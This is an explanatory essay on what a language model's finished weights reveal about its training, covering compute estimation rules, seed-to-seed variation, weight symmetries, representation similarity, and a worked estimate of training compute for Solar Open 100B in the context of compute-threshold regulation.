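# What a finished AI model can and cannot show about how it was trained

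## Training runs, finished weights and the problem of working backwards

An AI model of the kind behind today's chatbots is a large file of numbers called weights. Each weight sets the strength of a connection between two of the simple processing units that make up a neural network. Together with a description of how the units connect, the weights determine what the model outputs for any input. Developers produce the weights by training the model. An inspector who receives the finished file can run the model and study the weights, but the file does not record how much computing, which data or which earlier models went into it. Forensic inference is the attempt to work out this history from the finished model. It matters for laws that impose requirements on large training runs, disputes over copied models, and any future treaty that limits what states may train.

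### What happens in a training run

A training run begins with an initial set of weights, often random. The training program feeds the model a batch of examples, measures the error in its predictions, and changes every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this with further batches, thousands or millions of times. For language models, the examples are text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

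The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, divides model development into stages. Pre-training gives the model its broad base of information and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model for particular uses, with far less computing. During training, developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, so that they can resume after a crash without starting over. An inspector would receive the final weights.

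A model trained from scratch starts from random weights. Many others build on existing models. A developer can load someone's published weights and continue training them. In distillation, a new model (the student) learns from the outputs of an existing one (the teacher), so the student acquires what the teacher learned with much less computing. In upcycling, a developer builds a larger model out of a trained smaller one and trains it further. A model's training history consists of its starting weights, the data and their order, the settings, the computing, and any earlier models it was built on or learned from.

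### Counting the arithmetic

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations spent on training, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). For language models there is a rule of thumb:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters (weights) the model uses for each token and D is the number of training tokens. Wani, Page and colleagues (2026) explain the factor of six in *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models*. Computing a prediction takes about two operations per parameter per token, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to change the weights takes about four more.

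*Apertus* (2025), the technical report on an openly documented Swiss model, gives 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens. With these figures, the rule yields 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The developers' own more detailed estimate is 6.74 × 10²⁴, about 7 per cent higher. The factor of six is approximate, and *Hugging Carbon* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2026) puts the true value between 5 and 8, depending on the model's design.

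The rule counts only the parameters a model uses for each token. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a small part of the network. *ÜberWeb* (2026) lists one such model, Trinity Large, with 400 billion parameters in total but 13 billion active per token. For training on 17 trillion tokens, the rule gives 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using the total parameter count instead would give a figure about thirty times too high.

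An inspector can read the parameter count, N, off the file, but not the number of training tokens, D, because models trained on one trillion and fifteen trillion tokens can have files of exactly the same size and layout. In practice, D usually comes from the developer's own statement of what it trained and how, and these statements are patchy. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) checked the documents for 41 model releases against 24 disclosure criteria. Of these releases, 37 gave the size of the training data adequately, but only two met the full criterion for final training compute. Of the 27 releases that offered weights without most of the development materials, none documented the mix of subject areas in the data to the required standard.

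### The problem stated formally

Write h for a training history, w for the final weights and f for the model's behaviour, meaning the output it gives for every possible input. Training turns h into w, and running the model turns w into f:

h → w → f

Both arrows are many-to-one. Different histories can end in the same weights, and different weights can produce the same behaviour.

It is easy to prove that different sets of weights can produce the same behaviour. If two of the ten processing units in a network layer are swapped, along with all their incoming and outgoing connections, the file changes but every output stays the same. Those ten units have 3,628,800 possible orderings, and real layers have thousands of units. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys many such transformations and defines them generally as changes g to the weights w for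 which the output f(g·w, x) = f(w, x) for every input x. Two models related in this way are functionally equivalent. Models that give nearly the same outputs on the inputs someone has tested are only functionally similar, which is a much weaker relationship and far more common. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (2025) provides an example in which the training data differ too. It describes a method that uses a model's published weights to select a substitute dataset from a large body of text. Models trained on the substitute in some cases came close to the original's performance.

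Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, points out that the settings, the random seed and the sequence of data nearly determine the weights, although tiny hardware-level differences make even identical runs drift apart. Because millions of numbers would have to match, it is plausible that nobody could easily find a second honest run, on different data, that produces exactly the same weights. But runs can still end in the same weights when their histories differ in other ways. One run may have crashed and restarted from a checkpoint, for example, or its developer may have trained five other models on the side and deleted them.

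An inspector who has the weights can recover the set H(w) of all training histories that would have led to them. An inspector who can only query the model faces a larger set, H(f), which contains every history that leads to any weights with the same behaviour. Other kinds of evidence can shrink either set, but the inspector knows what happened only if a single history remains.

People who ask how a model was trained may be asking any of three questions with different answers. The first is which history in H(w) actually occurred. A court deciding whether one company copied another's model needs to know this, or at least the part that concerns the copying. The second is the least compute that any history in the set uses. If even that amount is over a limit, the developer must have exceeded the limit. The third is the most compute that any history in the set uses, which a developer needs to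 know to show that it stayed under a limit.

### Why the weights set no upper limit

The weights can't establish an upper limit on the compute used in training. For any history that fits the weights, there is another in which the developer also spent a week training onward from a checkpoint, disliked the result, discarded it and went back. That history uses more compute and ends in the same file. Any number of such weeks can be added, so no history in H(w) uses the most compute.

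People disagree about whether discarded work counts as part of a model's training. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) argues that discarded branches and repeated computations should count, since leaving them out would let developers hide large parts of a project. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had recommended leaving them out. Whichever convention a regulator picks, the weights do not show the discarded work.

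Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, report that AI companies spend most of their research compute before the final run begins, on experiments at various scales, synthetic data and models that are never released. Even honest records of compute use can be incomplete. The Apertus developers report about 6 million chip-hours for their main run and say the true number is higher because the count omits failures and downtime.

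An upper limit on training compute has to come from outside the model, for example from the chips used. The Apertus team estimates that, with everything set up, its run would take about 90 days on 4,096 chips. If each chip can do at most 10¹⁵ operations per second, the peak that Wani and colleagues assume for a comparable Nvidia chip, the whole cluster could not have exceeded roughly 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in that time. This limit is about five times the actual figure, and it holds only if no other chips were used, which the weights cannot show.

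### What a lower limit depends on

A lower limit on the computing used looks more promising, because a highly capable model surely took some minimum amount. To get a useful limit, the inspector has to consider only histories of the model that some known method could carry out, from starting points that were actually available. Without those restrictions, the limit is close to zero, because somebody could have copied the file. The limit is therefore only as reliable as the inspector's judgment about which methods and starting points to include.

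Training methods improve fast. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 language models released between late 2022 and early 2025, using the 6ND rule and scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Progress shared across the field cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 over the period. The least compute any major developer used to reach one modest score fell fiftyfold, or close to 8,000-fold with small developers included. Even after the researchers adjusted for release date and developer, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency were 41 times as compute-efficient as those at the 10th.

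*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that the compute needed for a fixed capability falls between 2-fold and 400-fold a year, with a median of about tenfold, but cautions that the data are thin. If tenfold is right, an inspector who could infer that a model took at least 10²⁵ FLOP under last year's methods could infer only 10²⁴ under this year's. A developer with an unpublished method could have used even less without the inspector knowing.

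Two points count in favour of lower bounds. First, Mertens and colleagues also found that compute accounts for 80 to 90 per cent of performance among the best-scoring models, so a model near the top of the field is unlikely to have been trained with little compute. Second, all these figures concern test scores, which are a very coarse summary of behaviour. The weights hold far more detail, and an inspector who can exploit it may be able to rule out low-compute training histories that a score alone would allow. One attempt to do so, for the Korean model Solar Open 100B, produced a numerical result.

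The other restriction, on starting points, changes the answer by even larger factors. Marginal compute is what the last developer used, starting from whatever models were already available. Lineage compute adds the compute of every earlier model that the final one was built on or learned from. Wani and colleagues compare the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-8B, which took about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP to pre-train, with a distilled model of the same size, which they put at 8.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP. They conclude that distillation is over 2,000 times more efficient. However, the distilled model started from Qwen3-8B's pre-trained weights and learned from a teacher of 685 billion parameters. The smaller figure includes generating the training data with the teacher and training the student on it, but not the earlier training of either model. The distilled model's lineage compute is therefore greater than Qwen3-8B's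 pre-training compute.

Continued training produces a smaller version of the same gap. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a 70-billion-parameter successor to Apertus, made by training the earlier model's weights on roughly 2 trillion more tokens. By the 6ND rule, the new pre-training used 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP. Including the original 15 trillion tokens brings the total to 7.1 × 10²⁴, more than eight times as much. *KITE* (2026), which describes an upcycled model, counts the compute from both stages, with 168 billion tokens for the small source model and 223 billion for the enlarged one. Its reported compute per token implies that the source stage used about 30 per cent of the total. If another company had published the source model, the developers could have left out that 30 per cent and still reported their own compute accurately.

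The right count depends on its purpose. Marginal compute suits questions about what a single developer can do with the chips it has. Lineage compute makes more sense as a stand-in for the model's capability, since a student benefits from its teacher's training whoever paid for it. Casper and colleagues take a middle position. They would count a teacher that the developer trained itself but exempt models that anyone can download for free, partly because the records behind such models are often too poor to support a count. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, would instead have regulators correct for reuse, assuming that it reduces the compute needed by a factor of up to about ten. They concede that the experiments behind that estimate were not designed to measure it.

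### The Prover, the Verifier and what they disagree about

Research on verifying how AI models were trained usually describes two parties. The Prover trains models and must show that it followed a rule, and the Verifier checks whether it did. Shavit considers a government overseeing a company, or states overseeing one another, and assumes that the Prover will cheat only if it can still appear compliant. The rule might limit total compute, forbid certain training data, or require approval before a large run. More recent work uses the same roles. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), the Prover operates a computing cluster and must show that it ran no undeclared work there.

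Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, gives the practical reason for regulating training even though the harm comes from a model's use. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, which are hard to hide, while running the finished model takes a few. The weights of the largest open models fit in about a terabyte, and once copies exist, nobody can convincingly show that all of them are gone. Barnett wants governments to keep the ability to restrain AI development in case they later decide they must. For that case he considers an international ban on training above a compute threshold, enforced by monitoring data centres, but he does not call for a ban now. Existing law is milder. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and imposes duties on that basis. Both approaches require finding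 out what a training run consisted of, possibly long after it ended and from a developer with reasons not to be fully truthful.

On one view, forensic inference can contribute only a little here, because the final weights yield at best a conditional lower bound on training compute. Such a bound may expose a violation, but it cannot certify compliance, because the Prover may have used more compute than can be inferred from the weights. Certifying compliance requires monitoring the chips or having the Prover submit tamper-evident records during training.

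Those who hold the opposing view accept the logic but doubt that it matters so much in practice. H(w) may be enormous in theory, but a Prover who lies has to give a specific false history that survives inspection. A model built on someone else's weights may resemble its parent in ways that are laborious to remove, and a fabricated training record has to match the finished weights. This sort of disguise takes compute and skill, may reduce performance, and leaves traces. Few will bother if it costs more than honest training would have. Shavit is wary of relying on this, since a state might gladly pay double to train a forbidden model undetected.

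What a Prover has to disguise in a model's weights depends on what it is lying about. If it claims a borrowed model as its own work, it has to deal with any traces the parent model left there, whereas if it hides a second training run, the weights contain nothing to disguise.

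## Repeated training runs that end in similar models

Researchers can test how much of a training history shows in the finished model by training the same model several times and changing as little as possible. They usually change the random seed, the number that starts the training program's random number generator. In most language model training, the seed determines the initial weights and the order of the training data. Model size, data, settings and training compute stay the same, so two developers could truthfully make identical declarations about two such runs.

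### How close the scores are

In *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues compared fifty runs of this kind. They trained 45 models and added five from Pythia, an existing family of open language models, for a total of ten seeds at each of five sizes between 14 million and 410 million parameters. Each model trained for 143,000 steps on the Pile, a collection of English documents. Within each size, accuracy on multiple-choice tests was consistent across seeds. The researchers found only two runs more than two standard deviations from the average for their size, both at 410 million parameters. In both, the training loss (the prediction error that training reduces) had spiked partway through.

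Final loss varies very little between healthy runs. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports a standard deviation of 0.008 over five runs of a 300-million-parameter model. If two models' losses differ by that much, one typically gives the correct next token a probability less than 1 per cent higher than the other does. Changing only the initial weights, or only the data order, produced almost as much spread as changing both.

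Larger models behave much the same way. Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, trained ten 7-billion-parameter models on 210 billion tokens each, in the same order, varying only the initial weights. On HellaSwag, a test of 10,042 questions about how a passage continues, the models averaged 70.08 per cent with a standard deviation of 0.12 points, or about 12 questions. Scores varied more on short tests. On HumanEval, which has only 164 programming problems, the models averaged 11.89 with a standard deviation of 1.75 points. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports average scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 for three seeds of a 3-billion-parameter model.

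By contrast, *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that benchmark accuracy varied greatly across eight seeds of a 1.3-billion-parameter model, even when only the initial weights changed, although HellaSwag scores and prediction error stayed fairly stable. The tests themselves may explain part of this variation. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) trained twenty 1-billion-parameter models, ten with different data orders and ten with different initial weights. The benchmarks that varied most between seeds were largely the ones that also varied most between neighbouring checkpoints of a single run. On one science exam, a 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy varied within a range of 1.7 points over its last 30 checkpoints, so an inspector can infer nothing about two models' training from a one-point gap on a test like that.

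Reruns of one training recipe end with similar scores, so a model's score helps in estimating the compute used to train it. But this similarity also means that the score cannot be used to tell which run produced the model.

### Different answers behind the same score

Van der Wal and colleagues also checked whether models with equal scores gave the same answers. They used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

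κ = (p − c) / (1 − c)

Here p is the share of questions on which two models choose the same answer, and c is the share expected by chance. Kappa with the original run peaked at about 0.7 early in training, then settled near 0.5. If each question has four options and the models choose each option equally often, c is 25 per cent, and a kappa of 0.5 means the models agree on 62.5 per cent of the questions.

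Models this small get many questions wrong, so two of them can differ on many answers. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) describes a rule of thumb that two independently trained models disagree about as often as each of them errs. If the rule held for the HellaSwag results above, two runs whose totals differed by a dozen or so questions would still disagree on about 3,000. The rule would also mean that models disagree less as they improve, so a very strong model's answers to an easy test would be weak evidence of its origin.

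Answers to multiple-choice questions are a crude measure, because a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared these probabilities for five of the *PolyPythias* seeds at each size. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two models give identical probabilities p and q to every token s:

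KL(p‖q) = Σ p(s) log [p(s)/q(s)]

The models began with nearly uniform probabilities. Up to about step 256 they grew more alike as they learned how common each word is. Then they began to use context and moved sharply apart until about step 2,000. After that, the larger models slowly became more alike again, while the smallest ended about as far apart as they had started. Prediction error fell throughout, even while the models were moving apart. Most of the lasting disagreement was over rare words and nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare words, the models finished further apart than they began.

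These differences show up in ordinary text. Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025), in *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, trained three 1-billion-parameter models on the same data with different seeds and confirmed that their benchmark scores were nearly identical. They then trained a classifier on a million texts from each model. It identified which model had written a new text 46.1 per cent of the time, compared with 33.3 per cent for guessing. Counting word pieces alone gave 44.5 per cent. When only the initial weights differed, accuracy fell to 39.9 per cent. Models from different developers were much easier to tell apart. With six public models of about 7 billion parameters, the classifier was right 85 per cent of the time, compared with 16.7 per cent for guessing.

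The 46.1 per cent figure is for a single text of a few hundred words, and pooling many texts should raise it considerably. A more serious limit is that the method needs samples from every candidate model. It can match a text to one of three known models, but it cannot identify the data, compute or seed used to train a model when there is nothing to compare that model with.

### Reordering the units

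An inspector with the weights has far more detail to work with, but some of that detail is arbitrary, because reordering a layer's units changes the file and not the outputs. A little algebra shows why. Suppose a hidden layer, one between a network's input and output, has incoming weights W₁, offsets b₁ and outgoing weights W₂, so that for an input x it computes

W₂ σ(W₁x + b₁)

where σ is a simple function applied to each unit separately. Let P be a permutation matrix, which reorders the units. Replace W₁ with PW₁, b₁ with Pb₁ and W₂ with W₂Pᵀ. Because σ treats every unit alike, P passes straight through it and cancels against Pᵀ.

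A layer of 4,096 units has 4,096! orderings, or about 10^13,019. A model with 32 such layers has about 10^416,600. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) point out in *Git Re-Basin* that only the random seed determines which of these equivalent versions a run ends in. If a developer reordered the units in the initial weights and repeated the run on the same data, every training step would preserve the new order, and the run would end in a reordered copy of the original model.

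This ambiguity alone is a minor problem for an inspector, since the runs that produced the equivalent files could have used the same data, compute and procedure. It matters more when someone reorders a copied file to make it look new, because an inspector comparing the files number by number would then miss the copy.

Transformers, the design behind most current language models, allow further changes to their weights that leave their behaviour the same. Their attention heads control how much each token draws on the others. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) explains that a standard head uses two of its weight matrices, the query and key matrices, only through their product. Multiplying one by an invertible matrix and adjusting the other to compensate therefore leaves the head's behaviour unchanged. One can also rotate the coordinates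 in which the layers pass information to one another. Because these changes are continuous, a transformer has infinitely many exact equivalents, apart from rounding.

### Whether independent runs are the same network in disguise

Entezari and colleagues conjectured in 2021 that much of the difference between independent runs is only a matter of ordering. The usual test is to reorder one network to match the other as well as possible and then average their weights. If corresponding units do the same job, the average should work about as well as the originals. Researchers measure the failure as a loss barrier. With A and B as the two sets of weights and L as the loss, it is the largest value of

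L((1 − λ)A + λB) − ½[L(A) + L(B)]

as λ goes from 0 to 1. A barrier of zero means that every mixture of the two networks works at least as well as the originals do on average.

Ainsworth and colleagues wrote an algorithm that pairs units with similar weights and finishes in seconds or minutes. It removed the barrier for simple networks trained on handwritten digits and for wide image networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. On ImageNet, a much larger image collection, it cut the barrier by only 67 per cent. Barriers also remained between narrow networks and between networks early in training. These results are weak evidence that no better ordering exists, because nobody can try them all. However, the researchers also constructed artificial networks that no reordering could connect, which implies that the effect depends on how people train networks, not only on their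 design. *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) identifies a weakness in the version for merging more than two models, which aligns each network with an average of the others, even though that average may itself be a bad network.

Transformers proved harder, but Theus and colleagues brought the barrier to zero for small image transformers by using rotations as well as reorderings. For two small language models in the style of GPT-2, the barrier was 4.35 with no alignment, 1.57 after matching weights and 0.41 with the team's best method. At a barrier of 0.41, the worst mixture typically gives the correct token a probability about a third lower than the originals do. In its summary of the field, *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) says that straight-line mixing usually fails on raw weights and often works once researchers account for the symmetries.

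A zero barrier means that the networks on the straight line between two sets of weights all work, even if the two sets do not match. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) compared units across five GPT-2 models with different seeds, using 100 million tokens of text, and found that only 1 to 5 per cent consistently responded to the same inputs as a unit in another model. Independently trained language models therefore do not appear to be the same network with its units in a different order, at least at the level of single units.

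### Whether internal representations converge

Models that don't match unit by unit might still organise information in the same way. Each layer turns an input into a list of numbers called a representation. "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" (Huh et al., 2024) proposes that as models become more capable, their representations grow more alike, even across different designs, datasets and types of input such as images and text, because the models are all approaching the same statistical model of the world. If so, unrelated frontier models will have similar representations, and this similarity will be weaker evidence of copying.

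Two models' representations may have different lengths, so researchers compare patterns of similarity across many inputs. A local measure counts how many of each input's k nearest neighbours are the same in both models. A global measure, such as centred kernel alignment, compares the whole pattern of similarities among the inputs.

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed that larger models can score higher on such measures for reasons unrelated to convergence. With n inputs and representations of length d, the global score for unrelated models grows roughly as d/n, so wider models look more alike. For unrelated models of any width, the expected overlap in k nearest neighbours is k/(n − 1), or about 1 per cent with ten neighbours and 1,000 inputs. Depth also inflates scores, because researchers often report the best match among all pairs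 of layers. Two 32-layer models have 1,024 pairs, so a high score is more likely to occur by chance.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the inputs so that they no longer corresponded between the models, then recomputed the same statistic many times. They counted only similarity beyond what the shuffled data produced. The global trend towards convergence largely disappeared. Models were still similar in which inputs were neighbours, but not in the distances between them.

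The dispute over convergence continues. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but acknowledges no consensus on what the representations converge to. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply to Gröger and colleagues that correcting for taking the maximum over layers can itself remove the global trend, which leaves the question open. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) notes that the local and global measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale, so the contrast between them is hard to interpret. A philosophical critique, *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), warns that some of the apparent alignment may be spurious correlation.

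*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that nobody can assess the hypothesis without first specifying what to compare and which differences to ignore. Almost any two models match on a finite sample if the standard is loose enough, while models of different widths generally cannot match under a strict one. In forensic work too, a finding that two models are "90 per cent similar" means little unless the inspector names the measure and reports how unrelated models score on it.

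Two models could agree perfectly on these measures and still have different weights. Reordering a layer's units leaves all the distances between its representations unchanged, so all 10^13,019 orderings of a 4,096-unit layer would count as identical.

### What still tells two runs apart

*Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) compares models using profiles of the attention on each token in 850 documents. The profiles agreed at 0.97 on average for a base model and its instruction-tuned version, 0.82 for Pythia models of the same size with different seeds, and 0.76 for models from different labs with different data. The seed comparison used longer stretches of text, so its figure is not directly comparable with the others, but the gap suggests that a model retrained with a new seed differs more from the original than a modified copy does. *Transformers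 Are Born Biased* (2026) reports that random initial weights give each model slight preferences among tokens, which remain detectable throughout later training. Statistical tests can use such traces to check whether two models are related.

Of the three kinds of similarity, only equal scores make a run impossible to identify, because many seeds and many other recipes could have produced them. Models with similar outputs are easier to tell apart, since a large enough sample of text can separate models that differ only in seed. The weights from independent runs do not match closely, even after the best reordering of neurons anyone has found, so an inspector who has both sets of weights can easily tell them apart.

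An inspector with only one model file can learn much less. The weights may be specific to a single run, but the inspector needs another model, a checkpoint or a declared starting point to make any use of the mark left by the seed. Recovering the seed would also do little to help a regulator who wants to know how much compute was used, because the reruns at each size all used the same amount, so the differences between them carry no information about it.

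## Estimating the training compute of Solar Open 100B from the finished model

Solar Open 100B is a language model that the South Korean company Upstage described in January 2026, and anyone can download its weights. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) gives 102.6 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active for each token, and 19.7 trillion tokens of pre-training data. The 6ND rule then yields

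C ≈ 6 × (12 × 10⁹) × (19.7 × 10¹²) = 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This is about a seventh of the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵. An inspector who doubts Upstage's account can check only part of this calculation against the model file.

### What the file shows and what Upstage has to declare

The declared parameter counts are correct. Solar is a mixture of experts with 48 layers, each containing 129 small sub-networks called experts. Each expert has three matrices of 4,096 by 1,280 weights, or 15.7 million weights in total, so the experts together hold 97.4 billion. The attention matrices add 3.6 billion, and the two tables that convert tokens into the model's internal numbers and back add 1.6 billion. The sum is 102.6 billion, which matches the declared total.

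For each token, the model uses nine experts per layer, one that is always on and eight that it selects from the other 128. Nine experts in each of the 48 layers hold 6.8 billion weights in total, and the attention matrices and the tables bring this to 12 billion. The number eight is stored in a configuration file, not in the weights. An inspector could test it by running the model with other values, which should make it perform worse.

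Developers count active parameters differently. A model looks up rows in its input table rather than multiplying by it, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) leaves this table out of its count for another language model. Leaving it out for Solar lowers the estimate to 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The difference is larger for models with few active parameters and a big vocabulary. For one such model, vLLM's usage guide, *K2 Horizon 36B*, gives 5.95 billion active parameters, while the developers' report, *K2-Horizon* (2026), leaves out both tables and gives 4.67 billion.

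The model file does not record the number of training tokens, so an inspector can only check whether Upstage's statements about it agree with one another. They mostly do. Upstage lists four phases of 10.8, 5.3, 2.7 and 1.2 trillion tokens, which add up to 20 trillion, not the stated 19.7 trillion. Multiplying each phase by its declared share of synthetic text gives 4.5 trillion synthetic tokens, which matches the figure Upstage states separately. The text also mentions a final phase of 1.5 trillion tokens that is missing from the breakdown. If that phase was additional, the total would be 21.5 trillion.

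The declared training speed is also consistent with the planned three months. Upstage reports 7,200 tokens per second on a cluster of 480 Nvidia B200 chips. This must be the speed per chip, because the run would have taken 87 years if the whole cluster had processed only 7,200 tokens per second. At 7,200 per chip, it takes 66 days.

Agreement between the phases and the total token count is weak evidence, because a developer who invents a total can easily invent phases that add up to it. If the 19.7 trillion token count is true, 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP is a lower bound on the whole project's compute, since the calculation covers only the main run. If the inspector does not trust the token count, the figure is neither a lower nor an upper bound.

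### Inferring the tokens from the loss

Models trained on more data predict text better, so an inspector might try to work back from the quality of the predictions to the number of tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues provided a formula for this in 2022, after training over 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of data. It gives the loss L (the average prediction error per token) as a function of the parameters N and the training tokens D:

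L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data. The second term is the loss added by the model's finite size, and the third is the loss added by finite data. In *Chinchilla scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found that the original constants fitted the data poorly. They reconstructed part of the data from the published plots and obtained E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658.

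Solving for D gives

D = [B / (L − E − A/N^α)]^(1/β)

The formula suits Chinchilla, a dense model, meaning one that uses all its parameters for every token. Hoffmann and colleagues trained it with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens. For these values, the formula gives a model-size penalty of 0.0815, a data penalty of 0.0752 and a predicted loss of 1.9739. If the inspector measures a loss 0.01 too low, the data penalty appears to be 0.0652 and the inferred D rises to 2.07 trillion tokens, 48 per cent too many. If the measured loss is 0.01 too high, the inferred D falls to 1.0 trillion, 29 per cent too few.

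An error of 0.01 in the loss is small, since changing only the random seed produced a standard deviation of 0.008 in the 300-million-parameter runs described earlier. Training settings can matter more. *K2-V2* (2025), a report on an open 70-billion-parameter model, compares pilot runs with different schedules for the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights. Lowering the rate to zero by the end of training gave a loss of 2.815, while lowering it only to a tenth of its peak gave 2.845. In the Chinchilla example, a loss 0.03 too low would make the estimate of D four times too high.

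The problem gets worse with longer training, because the data penalty shrinks and the same error in the loss becomes a larger share of it. At Solar's 19.7 trillion tokens, the penalty is 0.0286, so an error of up to 0.01 in either direction would put the estimate of D anywhere from 8.7 to 64 trillion tokens. If the measured loss were 0.03 too low, the formula would have no solution, because even unlimited data would not bring the predicted loss that low.

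### Why the formula does not carry over to Solar

These calculations assume that the formula is exactly right and only the measurement is wrong. However, the formula's constants are specific to one collection of text and one way of splitting it into tokens, so the formula can be far off on other text. For example, the *K2-V2* pilot, a dense model with 257 million parameters, was trained on 41.5 billion tokens, and its developers measured the loss on a different collection. Putting the better of the two losses into the formula gives 12.3 billion tokens, less than a third of the true number.

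Token length also differs between models. In ordinary Korean answers, Solar's tokens average 4.69 bytes, compared with 3.45 for OpenAI's gpt-oss. If the two models predicted the same text equally well, Solar's loss per token would be 36 per cent higher because each of its tokens covers more text. An inspector can correct for this by measuring loss per byte, but then needs a scaling law fitted to loss per byte.

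For mixture-of-experts models, it is also unclear which parameter count to use as N. The model-size penalty is 0.150 with Solar's 12 billion active parameters and 0.071 with all 102.6 billion. The difference of 0.079 is almost three times the entire data penalty, from which the inspector hopes to estimate D. Solar is also far from the conditions the law was designed for. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended about 20 training tokens per parameter, and Solar had about 190 per parameter, or 1,600 per active parameter.

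Finally, the released model has gone through post-training, which rewards useful answers instead of accurate prediction of ordinary text. Its loss on web pages may therefore have risen while its test scores improved. The inspector would need the checkpoint from the end of pre-training, which perhaps only the developer has. For Solar, a token count estimated from the loss is neither a lower nor an upper bound.

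### A check against published training logs

An inspector can try these methods on a model whose training is already known. K2-Horizon is a family of six models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, released with training logs, data and 380 checkpoints. The dense 32-billion-parameter model and the sparse mixture-of-experts model, 36B-A4B, each trained on 21.9 trillion tokens, in 1.1 million steps of 19,922,944 tokens. The 6ND rule gives a pre-training compute of 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the dense model and 6.1 × 10²³ FLOP for the sparse one, a sevenfold difference.

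After further training on the same number of tokens, the dense and sparse models scored almost the same. The dense model scored 88.1 and the sparse one 86.9 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, while the sparse model scored higher on a programming test, 92.8 to 91.2. An inspector who estimated compute from scores alone would give both models about the same figure. Entering the active parameters into the scaling law would not help, because the law then predicts a loss gap of 0.10 between the two, nearly four times what unlimited extra data could make up. Using total parameters would work better for this pair, but one pair is not enough to establish a rule.

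The inversion fails completely for the family's largest model, which has 375 billion parameters. According to the logs, it trained for 450,000 steps on 15.1 trillion tokens, or 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Its training loss ended at 0.98, far below the 1.82 that the formula gives as the minimum. About 10 trillion tokens of the family's pre-training data are synthetic, and such text may be easier to predict. A change in the data partway through training also raised the loss, from an average of 0.88 at the end of the first phase to 0.98 at the end of the second, even though the model had seen 8 trillion more tokens by then. An inspector comparing the two checkpoints by loss would conclude that the later one had trained for less time.

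Test scores can also make a stage of training look much larger than it was. After pre-training, the largest model went through four more stages on selected data. The last three used 0.82 trillion tokens, about 5 per cent of everything before them, and raised its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 70.7 to 84.9. Over the same stages, its MMLU score rose by only 0.4 points.

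### How algorithmic progress distorts estimates from capability

An inspector could estimate the compute from a model with similar scores and known compute instead of using a formula. This is difficult because the compute needed for a given score falls every year. The fall is usually called algorithmic progress, though Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* argues that better data may account for most of it.

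Estimates of the speed of algorithmic progress vary widely. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate, based on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, that the compute needed for fixed performance halved every 8.4 months. This is a 2.7-fold reduction per year, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.8 to 6.3. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates a 16- to 60-fold reduction per year. It uses only the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute so far, and combines the trends using subjective weights. Epoch AI warns that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions behind such figures could change them by close to a factor of ten.

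Suppose that a year before Solar, another model had reached the same scores with 10²⁵ FLOP. Assuming progress of 2.7-fold a year, the inspector would infer that Solar took 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Assuming 60-fold, the inspector would infer 1.7 × 10²³. The estimates differ by a factor of 22 solely because of the assumed rate of progress.

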